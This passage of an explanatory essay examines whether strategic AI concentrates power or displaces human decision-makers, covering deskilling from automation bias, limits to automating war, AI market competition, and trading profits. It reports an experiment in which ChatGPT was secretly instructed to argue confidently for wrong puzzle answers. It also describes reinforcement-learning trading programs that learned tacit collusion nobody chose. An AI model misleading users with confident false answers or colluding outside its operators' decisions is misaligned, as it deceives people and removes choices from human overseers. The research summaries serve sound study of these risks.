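In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the more basic criticism that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government may organise, and their opponents may organise in response. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička argues that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology itself does.

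This is a strong objection to the idea that human control would decline smoothly and without resistance. Kulveit and colleagues say that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down protests, but it would need automated security forces first, so people would have the most leverage early on. The objection is weaker where the competitor is abroad. Citizens who persuade their own army to keep human review cannot do the same with another country's army, and their side could end up with a payoff of 1 in the delegation game. Jedlička also claims only to show that other futures are plausible, not to rule out disempowerment.

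Better measurements would help settle the disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They argue from incentives in their paper, and the version that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is labelled a position paper.

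### Losing the skill to overrule

Leaders could also lose control more slowly and without any rival, by keeping the right to overrule a system while losing the ability to tell when they should. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes this argument about military officers. It starts from what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to quickly see what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeatedly making their own judgements. If they routinely accept an AI system's recommendations, they lose that practice, and junior officers who have always had the system may never develop the skill.

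A more accurate system can make human reviewers worse at catching its errors. An officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations a year will see 100 mistakes if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only one if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. With fewer mistakes to find, the officer gets less practice at spotting them and has more reason to assume that there are none.

Some evidence of lost skill comes from other fields. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators and spreadsheets had not caused a similar decline. The paper's explanation is that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out how to solve the problem, while generative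 AI can do both. This research does not show how AI affects a general's judgement, but the mechanism would be the same.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for people adopting an AI system's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They tested for it with 1,372 participants and seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

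In the main experiment, some participants worked alone and others could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it a little over half the time, and they followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also 11.7 percentage points more confident than people working alone, although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

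Shaw and Nave then added a 30-second limit, which lowered scores but did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice. Participants who were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each answer was right rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without either. Even then, they scored only 45.5% when the AI was wrong, against 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve with no AI, so they would have done better on those puzzles without its help.

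Someone who cannot solve a puzzle may reasonably trust an assistant that is usually right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The participants were also not experts making decisions in their own field. Trained officers might be more sceptical, but they would rarely get the immediate feedback that helped the participants, because the effects of a bad strategic decision can take months to appear. A good commander must also be able to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

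These experiments measured what people did with one answer at a time, so they are not evidence that judgement decays over years. They do suggest why an organisation might not notice such a decline. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) makes this point about programmers, who can lose their understanding of their own software while the AI's help keeps them confident.

### Whether owners can gain power and lose control

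The claim that strategic AI concentrates power seems to contradict the claim that it displaces human decision-makers. If the AI entrenches its owners, it must do what they want, but if they no longer make the decisions, it is hard to see how the power can be theirs. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems do not challenge a ruler's authority "if successfully controlled". The concentration claim rests on the assumption that this condition is met, which proponents of the displacement claim dispute.

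An AI system can concentrate power in its owner and still displace the owner as a decision-maker if the owner sets the objective and lets the system choose the actions. A ruler might tell an AI system to keep the governing party in office and let it decide which laws to propose, whom to prosecute and what to tell the public. The officials who used to make those decisions would lose their say. The ruler would also give up many decisions, but could still change the objective.

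AI can also concentrate power first and later cause those who hold it to lose control. A leader who used AI to take power and then replaced the advisers who might have objected may, after some years, be unable to judge the system's advice without them.

It is less clear that AI both concentrates power and displaces human decision-makers when owners keep the profits but no longer make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people stay rich because they own capital, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. For example, the owners of an investment fund might receive $100 million a year from trades that nobody at the fund chose or could explain. They could legally switch the system off, but their clients would then move to a rival fund that still used one. As long as the owners wanted only the money, they would have no reason to notice any loss of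 control.

Suppose the fund's owners then decide that it should stop betting against their own country's currency. If they can make it stop and accept a smaller profit, they still have power over it. If nobody at the fund can identify the bets, or the owners cannot afford to lose clients, they have lost that power but kept their wealth. The concentration claim would then hold for their wealth, even though they had been displaced as decision-makers.

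## The argument that rivals, institutions and human judgement limit both effects

Both claims assume that AI can make good strategic decisions, that an owner who gets ahead can stay ahead, and that people will carry out what the AI recommends. Sceptics have challenged all three assumptions, and their best arguments could hold even if AI is useful.

### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a blurred photograph shows or where a convoy will be tomorrow. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. In the general rule for strategic AI, the probabilities are predictions and the score $U$ is a judgement.

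Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance that a building is an enemy command post and a 10% chance that it is a block of flats. One commander counts destroying the post as a gain of 1 and hitting the flats as a loss of 5. The expected score of a strike is $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$, so this commander strikes. A second commander has the same prediction and values the post equally, but counts hitting the flats as a loss of 20. The expected score is then $-1.1$, so this commander holds fire.

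Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, so armies that rely on AI will depend on people more. Their earlier version of the argument, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), compares this to the way people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. It also sorts military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

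| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aims** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Machines are risky (they may hit the wrong target) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They expect military operations to fall most often in the bottom right. Enemies also have a reason to push them there. If an army's AI becomes good at predicting one kind of attack, the enemy can switch to another or feed the system false data. Junior soldiers would then have to notice that the predictions are no longer accurate, weigh the local politics and perhaps reprogram the system.

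The same paper makes an exception for cases where a commander can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation. One judgement can then govern thousands of cases, and organisations have more reason to concentrate decisions at the top. This is close to Davidson's worry about obedient robots. The argument that human decision-makers will keep their role therefore applies only where nobody can write the rules beforehand.

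Keeping judgement out of the machine is also hard. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military AI as moving elements of judgement deeper into the system, ideally leaving people more time for higher-level choices. A program that ranks 80 possible targets has to weigh their importance. An engineer may have set those weights months earlier, and the officer who approves the list may never see them. Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good case that armies will need human judgement, but an army may still give its officers too little time to use it.

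### Why war is hard to automate

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. He argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for it. The designers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, could not test the system realistically, and could not repair it during a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Ordinary military software became reliable only because people fixed it in the field, as in Vietnam, where programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

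Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, thinks this objection still holds, for reasons more political than technical. Commercial AI works well because companies operate among shared standards, enforceable contracts and customers who want predictable things. These institutions produce consistent data and fairly settled aims. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak. Lindsay adds that a war is a sign that somebody has misjudged the balance of power, since both sides would otherwise prefer a deal to the losses of fighting.

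Lindsay then goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning:

1. The task has well-defined inputs and outputs.
2. Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
3. Clear goals and measures give feedback.
4. The task does not need long reasoning based on common sense or varied background knowledge.
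5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Users can tolerate some errors.
7. The task does not change quickly.
8. The task needs no special physical skill.

Lindsay thinks war makes only the sixth condition easier to meet, and even then not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. The seventh condition is a problem for anyone who expects AI to speed up war, because faster change would make its training outdated sooner. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of an army that resemble a civilian office, such as supply, recruitment and medical administration. Even there, people would have to repair the systems, negotiate access to data and settle disputes between departments.

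Some of this argument depends on what AI could do in 2023, when Lindsay treated all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction and called artificial general intelligence science fiction. Reasoning models have since made the first, fourth and fifth conditions less of an obstacle. They can start from a loosely described problem, work through it at length and explain their answer, though the explanation may not show how they reached it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents could complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. By the end of 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

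The conditions about examples, feedback and change are features of war, so a better model does not remove them. Recent progress has relied heavily on reinforcement learning in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer cannot check a war strategy in this way, and a machine still has to learn from war games, as Wiener pointed out. Lindsay's argument still gives strong reason to doubt that machines have learned to win wars, although it is now a weaker account of what they can reason about.

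Even if that doubt is justified, people may not stay in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes periods of hype in which overconfidence in a new technology leads to automation bias. An army could hand decisions to a system that makes them badly. The displacement claim would then be true, and the results would be worse than if the AI were competent.

Lindsay also makes a large concession to the concentration claim. AI works best when data is plentiful and people agree on the goal. A government that spies on its own citizens has plenty of data, and its officials may agree completely that the regime must survive. Lindsay expects AI to make strong institutions stronger, which is "great news for authoritarians and bad news for civil society". The same reasoning implies that a fully automated army is unlikely but automated repression is more likely.

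### Whether an advantage in AI lasts

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, this means

$$C(Q_1+Q_2)<C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, because a second track is very expensive to build and carries passengers the first could have carried. AI looks similar, since training a frontier model is expensive but answering one more question costs little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

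Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training an equally capable model keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better methods halve training costs every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3, but Goldstein and Salib argue that others can now train a similar model for about the same amount.

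Followers also benefit because extra computing brings smaller and smaller improvements. If doubling a model's performance takes 1,000 times as much computing, which is roughly the relationship they describe, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would still reach about 79% of its performance.

By the strict definition, AI might still be a natural monopoly, because a second company has to pay for a second training run. But that extra cost is small compared with the market. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion for training, $5 billion for running the model and more than $10 billion in revenue. Two companies sharing that market would together spend $7 billion, compared with $6 billion for a single company, and both could make money.

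They also doubt that AI companies will become entrenched as social networks did, with more users supplying more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. They argue that since late 2024, progress has depended mainly on building good problems and virtual environments for reinforcement learning. User feedback matters much less and can do harm, as when OpenAI found that one of its models had become too eager to please. Progress in AI has strengthened this part of their case, and they point out that the main arguments for natural monopoly predate that progress. Barnett (2026) also sees significant competition among the large AI platforms and little reason for antitrust action yet.

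Even if model makers compete, power may remain concentrated in other parts of the AI supply chain. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe parts of that chain as monopolies or markets with only a few firms. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models, but do not predict whether that will last. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over those of competitors who rent its computers.

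Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers are about six months behind the frontier. That delay matters more in a contest than in ordinary commerce, because an election or a coup may be over within six months, while a business that wants to summarise documents can wait for a cheaper model. Their evidence also comes mostly from released models, so it is weak evidence about a model that a company keeps for itself and uses to speed up its own research, which is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

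A rival with an equally good model may not be able to run it as much. In the figures above, running the model costs five times as much as training it, so a side with more computers could run many more copies.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 in which four competing AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it, or $100 billion, as profit. Customers get most of the benefit, and wealth may be more equal than it is now, but Goldstein and Salib still call the companies "immensely powerful". Their argument is a good answer to Carvalho's fear that a few suppliers will raise prices once customers depend on them, but a much weaker answer to the fear that someone will use AI to seize a government.

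### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that institutions will slow the adoption of AI even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Although a new model can pass a medical exam on the day of its release, a hospital still has to test a product built on it, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

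A capable system has only as much power as people give it, which matters to both claims. An AI that picks excellent investments cannot move money until someone connects it to an account, and the fund can limit how much it trades. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies this as its main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence, since they tend to assume that more capable systems will become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands, because they think this would itself concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those few failed.

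Radiology is a popular example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said this. This is good evidence against the idea that capable AI soon eliminates a profession's jobs, but weaker evidence against the claim that AI displaces human decision-makers, because the number of radiologists does not show how often they overrule the software.

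*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually at first and still become unlike earlier ones. Competition could also shorten delays in adoption, as in the delegation game. A general with a rival may not feel able to wait five years for better evidence, the way a hospital can.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on how well any single model performs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that people had become interested in their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model in 2026 does not refute their argument.

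In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) expected AI to reach near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but expected rare errors to keep it unsuitable for settings that need very high reliability until at least 2029. By the end of 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the first part of the forecast was coming true early. The second part could still be right, because a system that scores 99% on a test may be too unreliable for launching missiles.

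Adoption seems to be moving faster where mistakes are easy to fix. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write that AI agents already make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and add that this is the point of delegating to them. Two of the three also wrote the essay arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly. The two claims are compatible, because a competitive market can spread AI widely and still move many small decisions from people to machines.

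### Persuading the people who carry out a strategy

A brilliant plan achieves little if the people who have to carry it out ignore it. Gans makes this precise with a project involving three decisions, such as which markets a retailer enters, what kind of shops it opens and what it stocks. Revenue is

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\alpha_k\,\mathbf 1(d_k=T_k)+\gamma\sum_{k<l}\mathbf 1(d_k\text{ fits }d_l)$$

Here $d_k$ is the choice made on decision $k$, $T_k$ is the choice that would be best in isolation, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The firm earns $\alpha_k$ for getting decision $k$ right and $\gamma$ for each pair of choices that fit together. A strategist can therefore help by knowing more about one decision or by getting managers to make choices that fit together.

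The strategist, who may be a person or an AI, studies one decision. With formal control, the strategist simply makes it. Without control, the strategist gives advice, which the manager follows with probability $\rho$ and otherwise ignores. If the strategist is right with probability $\nu_S$ and the manager with probability $\nu_P$, the chance of a right decision is

$$\text{control: }\nu_S\qquad\qquad\text{advice: }\rho\,\nu_S+(1-\rho)\,\nu_P$$

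The difference is $(1-\rho)(\nu_S-\nu_P)$. Formal control adds most when the strategist knows much more than the manager but the manager will not listen.

Gans compares two decisions using invented numbers. A manager working alone is right 80% of the time about the supply chain and 60% of the time about entering a new market. The last two columns follow from the formulas above and leave out the gains from coordination.

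| Decision | Strategist | Strategist is right | Manager follows advice | Right with advice | Right with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | AI | 90% | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Supply chain | Human | 75% | 70% | 76.5% | 75% |
| New market | AI | 70% | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| New market | Human | 80% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

For the supply chain, the AI has plenty of data and can show the manager why its plan is better, so control adds only 1.5 percentage points. For the new market, control adds 6 points, but a human with no authority still does better than an AI with full authority. Gans concludes that an AI needs control most when it has a moderate amount of data. With very little data it has nothing useful to add, and with a great deal managers tend to agree with it anyway.

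The result is less secure than it looks. Gans admits that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people partly "lacks foundation" and comes from stereotypes. The paper's later formulas also use the manager's own confidence to value advice that the manager follows, even though the strategist chose the action. If we apply those formulas when the strategist and the manager would both judge the decision in isolation, greater agreement still reduces control's advantage in coordination but no longer reduces its advantage in getting that decision right.

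Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people resist a machine's advice. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but that this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Managers might discount its advice in the same way. But Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed an AI's wrong advice, so a high $\rho$ may show only that the AI sounds confident.

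Conversational AI weakens Gans's assumption that machines explain themselves badly. Gans also points out that one AI could discuss a strategy with every manager at once, which no chief executive has time to do. That would make it easier to carry out the AI's strategy and harder to say that the managers had chosen it.

The need to persuade people protects them only while they do the work. An owner who replaces reluctant managers with obedient AI agents raises $\rho$ to nearly 1 without persuading anybody. Davidson and colleagues fear that a head of state could do the same with a robot army. Resistance inside organisations limits strategic AI for now, but it also gives owners a reason to replace the people who resist with AI.

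### What better advice could do

Better decisions can benefit people who have no interest in who controls the software. The Jerusalem Post reports research by the economist Ashesh Rambachan on judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. When the analysis took into account the defendant's race and whether the charge was a felony, the average judge made systematic prediction mistakes about 24% of defendants. Replacing the judges with an algorithmic rule appeared to improve outcomes by 20%, measured by how many people were jailed and how many of those released failed to appear in court. Rambachan notes that the comparison depends on whether judges have useful information that is unavailable to the algorithm.

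Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. An algorithm might correctly predict that someone will miss a court date, but not that a text message or a bus fare would solve the problem. They also warn that officials often cannot measure what they care about, and that a system's training data rarely matches the conditions in which they use it. Rambachan's result is a reason to take algorithmic advice seriously, but it does not establish what a court should try to achieve.

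Better information might save lives in war by letting armies use less force. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that inaccurate weapons led armies to bomb whole areas, while guided weapons allowed smaller forces to attack particular targets. Better forecasts might also prevent some wars if, as Lindsay says, wars begin when somebody misjudges the balance of power. But both sides would need to believe the forecasts, and each has a reason to mislead the other's system.

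Lindsay also gives a reason to expect the opposite. War tests how much each side is willing to suffer, and fighting with robots does not show this. An enemy that cannot hurt its opponent's soldiers may attack civilians instead or drag the war out, so AI could save soldiers' lives while causing other people to die.

Cheap advice could help weaker actors most, because they have the least advice now. A national party already employs lawyers, pollsters and strategists, while a candidate for a town council may have none. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI could also favour small businesses by reducing the money and staff they need. If a free model gives the council candidate most of what a professional adviser would, the gap in the quality of advice narrows. The national party can still afford to have thousands of AI agents test messages every day, so the candidate gains most in contests where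 one good plan is enough.

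## Whether profits from AI trading last and accumulate

Suppose a fund owns 0.1% of the wealth in a market and earns 20% a year, while everyone else earns 7%. The figures are only an illustration. Each year, the fund's wealth grows by a factor of 1.20/1.07, or about 1.12, relative to everyone else's. It holds half of the total after $t$ years, where

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\left(\frac{1.20}{1.07}\right)^{t}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln 999}{\ln(1.20/1.07)}\approx 60$$

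The fund would hold about 1% of the wealth after 20 years and 9% after 40. This depends on the fund keeping its advantage. If its return slipped to 8%, the fund would need more than 700 years.

When the fund beats the market, its extra returns also come at other investors' expense. If the whole market grows by 7% a year, a fund with 0.1% of it can earn 20% and still leave the others 6.99%. Once the fund held 35%, a 20% return would take all of the market's growth. The other investors would earn nothing, and many would presumably leave.

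### Why a successful fund stops growing

A fund runs into trouble long before that, because its own orders move prices. Suppose it knows that a share is worth $1 more than its current price, and that every million shares it buys adds 10 cents to the price it pays for all of them. If it buys $x$ million shares, its profit in millions of dollars is

$$x(1-0.1x)$$

The fund can make at most $2.5 million, by buying 5 million shares. If it bought 10 million, it would earn nothing, because its own buying would push the price up to what the share is worth. Having ten times as much money to invest would not raise the maximum profit.

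The best-known example is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Gregory Zuckerman (2019), in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, reports that it earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors, later returned the remaining outsiders' money, and kept it at around $10 billion by paying out the profits. If $10 billion had stayed invested at 39% a year, it would have grown to about $270 billion in ten years. Instead, Medallion's owners received cash that they had to invest elsewhere at lower returns.

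Renaissance also runs funds open to outsiders. Institutional Investor reported that Medallion gained 76% in 2020, while the main outside fund lost about 20%. One year proves little, but Renaissance evidently could not use Medallion's methods to invest unlimited sums.

Copying is the other problem. If $n$ traders discover the same underpriced share, and each buys the amount that is best for itself given what the others buy, their combined profit in millions of dollars is

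$$\frac{10n}{(n+1)^2}$$

Total profit falls as the number of traders grows, even if none of them gets worse at forecasting. One trader makes $2.5 million, ten make about $830,000 between them, and a hundred make about $98,000 between them, or less than $1,000 each.

Profits from AI trading may shrink as more investors use it. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated trades based on the answers. The ratio of average return to risk fell from about 6.5 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.7 in 2022, 2.3 in 2023 and 1.2 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang connect falling returns with wider use of language models, which is plausible for the later years. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so its use can hardly explain the first and largest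 drop.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models one possible outcome, in which funds crowd into the same trades, their trading alters the patterns they were trying to predict, and each has to keep improving its AI to keep up. Each fund gains by adopting AI, as each country gained by delegating in the delegation game, but together they earn no more than the market does. The model also predicts more fragile markets. Even if funds only match the market on average, some could still win at the expense of others, and a few consistent winners would be enough for concentration.

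Public results so far give little sign that AI trading produces lasting winners. *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that funds using AI to choose shares beat comparable funds run by people but did not beat the market. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost between roughly 30% and 60%.

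Much better models have come out since then, and the results of a single two-week run with borrowed money depend as much on luck as on skill. The results also probably understate what the best private systems can do, because a firm whose AI reliably made money would have good reason to keep it out of public contests.

### Speed races in London

A tiny advantage can pay well if only the fastest trader gets anything. Suppose a dealer is offering a share at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. The dealer hurries to withdraw the offer while several trading firms hurry to accept it, and the outcome depends on who reaches the exchange first.

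Ordinary market data does not show these races, because it leaves out the losers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015. These include failed attempts to trade or to withdraw an offer, which show who raced and lost.

They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up around 20% of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

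A typical race was worth only about half the smallest possible price move. But there were so many races that they added about $5 to the cost of a $100,000 trade, or 0.005% of its value. The researchers estimated that races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that ending them would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%.

This is good evidence that a slight technical lead can give a handful of firms most of a particular kind of profit, but much weaker evidence of growing power. The same six firms also did most of the losing, and nine weeks of data is not enough to show whether they would still be ahead ten years later. The total profit is also modest, since Medallion alone would make more than $5 billion a year at its average return before fees. Winning a race also depends more on fast equipment than on good strategy.

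In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a lead of a millionth of a second matters. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries them out together at the price that balances buying and selling.

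The dealer in the example would usually have time to withdraw the offer before the auction. If not, the trading firms would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards £10.02, whereas now the fastest firm buys at £10.00. A firm that was 5 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second before the auction, a 1 in 20,000 chance. Batch auctions would therefore remove most of the reward for being slightly faster, but a firm with better forecasts would keep its advantage.

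### Programs that learn to hold back

Competition reduces trading profits only if traders don't collude. In the earlier example, two traders who both know the share is worth $1 more would earn the most by agreeing to buy less.

| What happens | A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 million shares | 3.33 million shares | $1.11 million | $1.11 million |
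| Both hold back | 2.5 million shares | 2.5 million shares | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| A breaks ranks | 3.75 million shares | 2.5 million shares | $1.41 million | $0.94 million |

Human traders would normally need an agreement to hold back from trading aggressively, because each is tempted to trade more than the others. Such an agreement would usually be illegal. In algorithmic collusion, trading programs learn to hold back without an agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether this could happen in a simulated financial market.

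In each round of their market, participants trade a new asset that pays out its true value at the end. Two AI speculators know that value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for instance because they need cash. A third group ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker (a dealer who takes the other side of trades) sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. It sets a price that balances getting close to the true value against the risk of being left holding too much of the asset.

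The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the current asset's value and the previous round's value and price. After choosing order $x$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, it updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',x')\right]$$

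Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\rho$ is the weight on future profits, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new results replace old ones. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, as in the main simulations, each new result moves the score 1% of the way towards the value that result implies. At first, the program mostly chooses orders at random. Over time it experiments less and usually picks the order with the highest score. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market works.

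To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues calculated

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi_C-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where $\pi_C$ is what the programs earned, $\pi_N$ what they would earn by competing, and $\pi_M$ what they would earn by acting as a single trader. Zero therefore means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many of the investors who ignore news, the average over 1,000 simulations was about 0.75.

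This effect raised profits by only about 10%, because two traders who compete already make $1.11 million each, as the table above shows, and a perfect cartel would give them $1.25 million, or 12.5% more. Three quarters of that gap is about 9%. If the fund in the opening example earned 10% more from its trading, its annual return would rise from 20% to 21.3%, and it would hold half of the market's wealth after 55 years instead of 60.

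The programs learned to hold back in two different ways. In quiet markets, they learned to respond to sharp price moves in a way that works like a threat. Early on, large orders score well because the other program is choosing at random. Later, when both programs place large orders, prices move sharply and profits fall, so the scores for large orders decline. After a modest price move, small orders still have fairly good scores, which eventually become the highest. After a sharp move, large orders remain the best choice. If one program places a large order while the other holds back, it therefore causes a sharp price move, and both place large orders in the next round, which lowers both programs' profits.

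Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round, but in the next one both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, $\Delta$ fell to zero.

In noisy markets, the previous price reveals little about what the other program did, so the threat does not work. The programs held back anyway because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program scores a large order at 100 and a small one at 98. If random buying makes the large order lose money, its score might drop to 95. The program then switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again, so the low score stays. If good luck instead raises the score to 105, the program keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the score back down. Scores that are too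 low therefore last longer than scores that are too high. Since random trading affects large orders most, both programs become too cautious, and their shared caution makes both more money.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In quiet markets, most of the extra profit comes from investors who ignore news, and in noisy ones it comes from noise traders. In both cases, prices become less accurate and trading becomes more expensive for others. If real firms used such programs, they would profit from collusion that nobody at the firms had decided on, which would be a small case of AI displacing human decision-makers.

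Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Collusion means a secret agreement, usually with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown is right about the ordinary meaning. His objection fits the noisy markets particularly well, because two programs that have each come to trade too cautiously are not cooperating in the ordinary sense.

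The objection does not remove the extra profit, though. Informed traders always hold back somewhat to avoid moving the price, but $\pi_N$ already accounts for that, so $\Delta$ measures only the caution beyond it. The dispute matters more for the law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and could find it difficult to act against programs that had neither.

It is less clear how far the result applies to real markets. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. Their programs took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle into stable behaviour, in a market whose rules never changed. At one round per second, that would be more than three years of stock exchange hours at the low end and more than 8,000 at the high end. Firms could train the programs in simulators, but the result would then hold only if the programs behaved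 the same way against different rivals.

The two programs also used the same learning method with identical settings, which the researchers think could happen in practice if firms build on similar AI models. When the researchers let the programs choose how quickly to discard old results, the programs sometimes chose less advanced settings and made more money together, although either could have gained by upgrading alone. A human manager who noticed that opportunity would probably take it. Collusion also weakened as the number of speculators grew, and higher profits give new firms a reason to enter.

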